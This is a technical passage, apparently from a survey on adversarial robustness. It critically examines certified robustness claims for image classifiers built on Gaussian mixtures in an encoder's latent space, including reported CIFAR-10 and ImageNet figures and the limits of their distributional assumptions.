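where Σ is the covariance of the class, π is its frequency, and the distance is in units of the noise described by Σ. This is the Bayes classifier for the fitted mixture. The difference between the two highest scores determines how far the latent representation can move before the answer changes. Dividing that distance by the most that the encoder can stretch a small change to the image gives a radius in pixels.

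For CIFAR-10, with L2 perturbations, they report:

| Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 90.14% |
| 0.25 | 84.5% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, certified accuracy was 45.7% at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. A slower method that first cleans the image with a generative model reached 67.0% and 42.2% at the same radii.

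The "certified" figures are unproven estimates. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the encoder's stretching with CLEVER, a method that samples points near each image. Sampling can miss the direction in which the encoder stretches most, and the computed radius is then too large.

If these figures are roughly right, the smallest possible robust error at an L2 radius of 0.5 is at most 21.8%, because one classifier has 78.2% robust accuracy there. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a change with an L2 length of about 0.43, which is within 0.5. The same classifier would therefore have at least 78.2% robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, well above Zhang and Sun's limit of 67.49%. The figures cannot be carried over to 8/255, because the L2 length there is 1.74.

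Real latent representations are only approximately normal, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that a small mismatch does limited harm. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the fitted distribution (a standard measure of mismatch) is at most κ, certified accuracy is lower than the fitted mixture predicts by at most

√(κ/2)

A divergence of 0.02 can weaken the guarantee by 10 percentage points and one of 0.5 can weaken it by 50, so the guarantee is useful only when the fit is very close. The reported evidence for a close fit is that every class in both datasets passed Mardia's test, which checks whether data are as symmetric as a normal distribution and have tails of the same weight. Data can pass that test and still differ from a normal distribution in other ways, so passing does not show that the divergence is small.

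This does not show that photographs are a Gaussian mixture. The added layers were trained to produce Gaussian clouds, so the clouds are partly a product of that training. The encoder also stretches some directions more than others, so an L2 ball around an image becomes an irregular region in the latent space. Earlier sections showed that for Gaussian classes, whether robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on how the shape of the perturbation set compares with the shape of the noise. A calculation with L2 balls in the latent space therefore applies to a different adversary from one who perturbs the image within an L2 ball.

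An encoder can also hide a conflict between accuracy and robustness by discarding information. In the weak-feature model with p = 0.95, suppose an encoder keeps the strong feature and drops all the weak ones. In its latent space, classifying by the sign of the strong feature gives both the smallest standard error and the smallest robust error, each 5%, so there is no conflict. In the original inputs, robustness lowers accuracy by 4.95 percentage points. Training an encoder to resist adversarial changes pushes it to discard such weak features, so the absence of a conflict in its latent space does not show that the pixels contain no other useful information.
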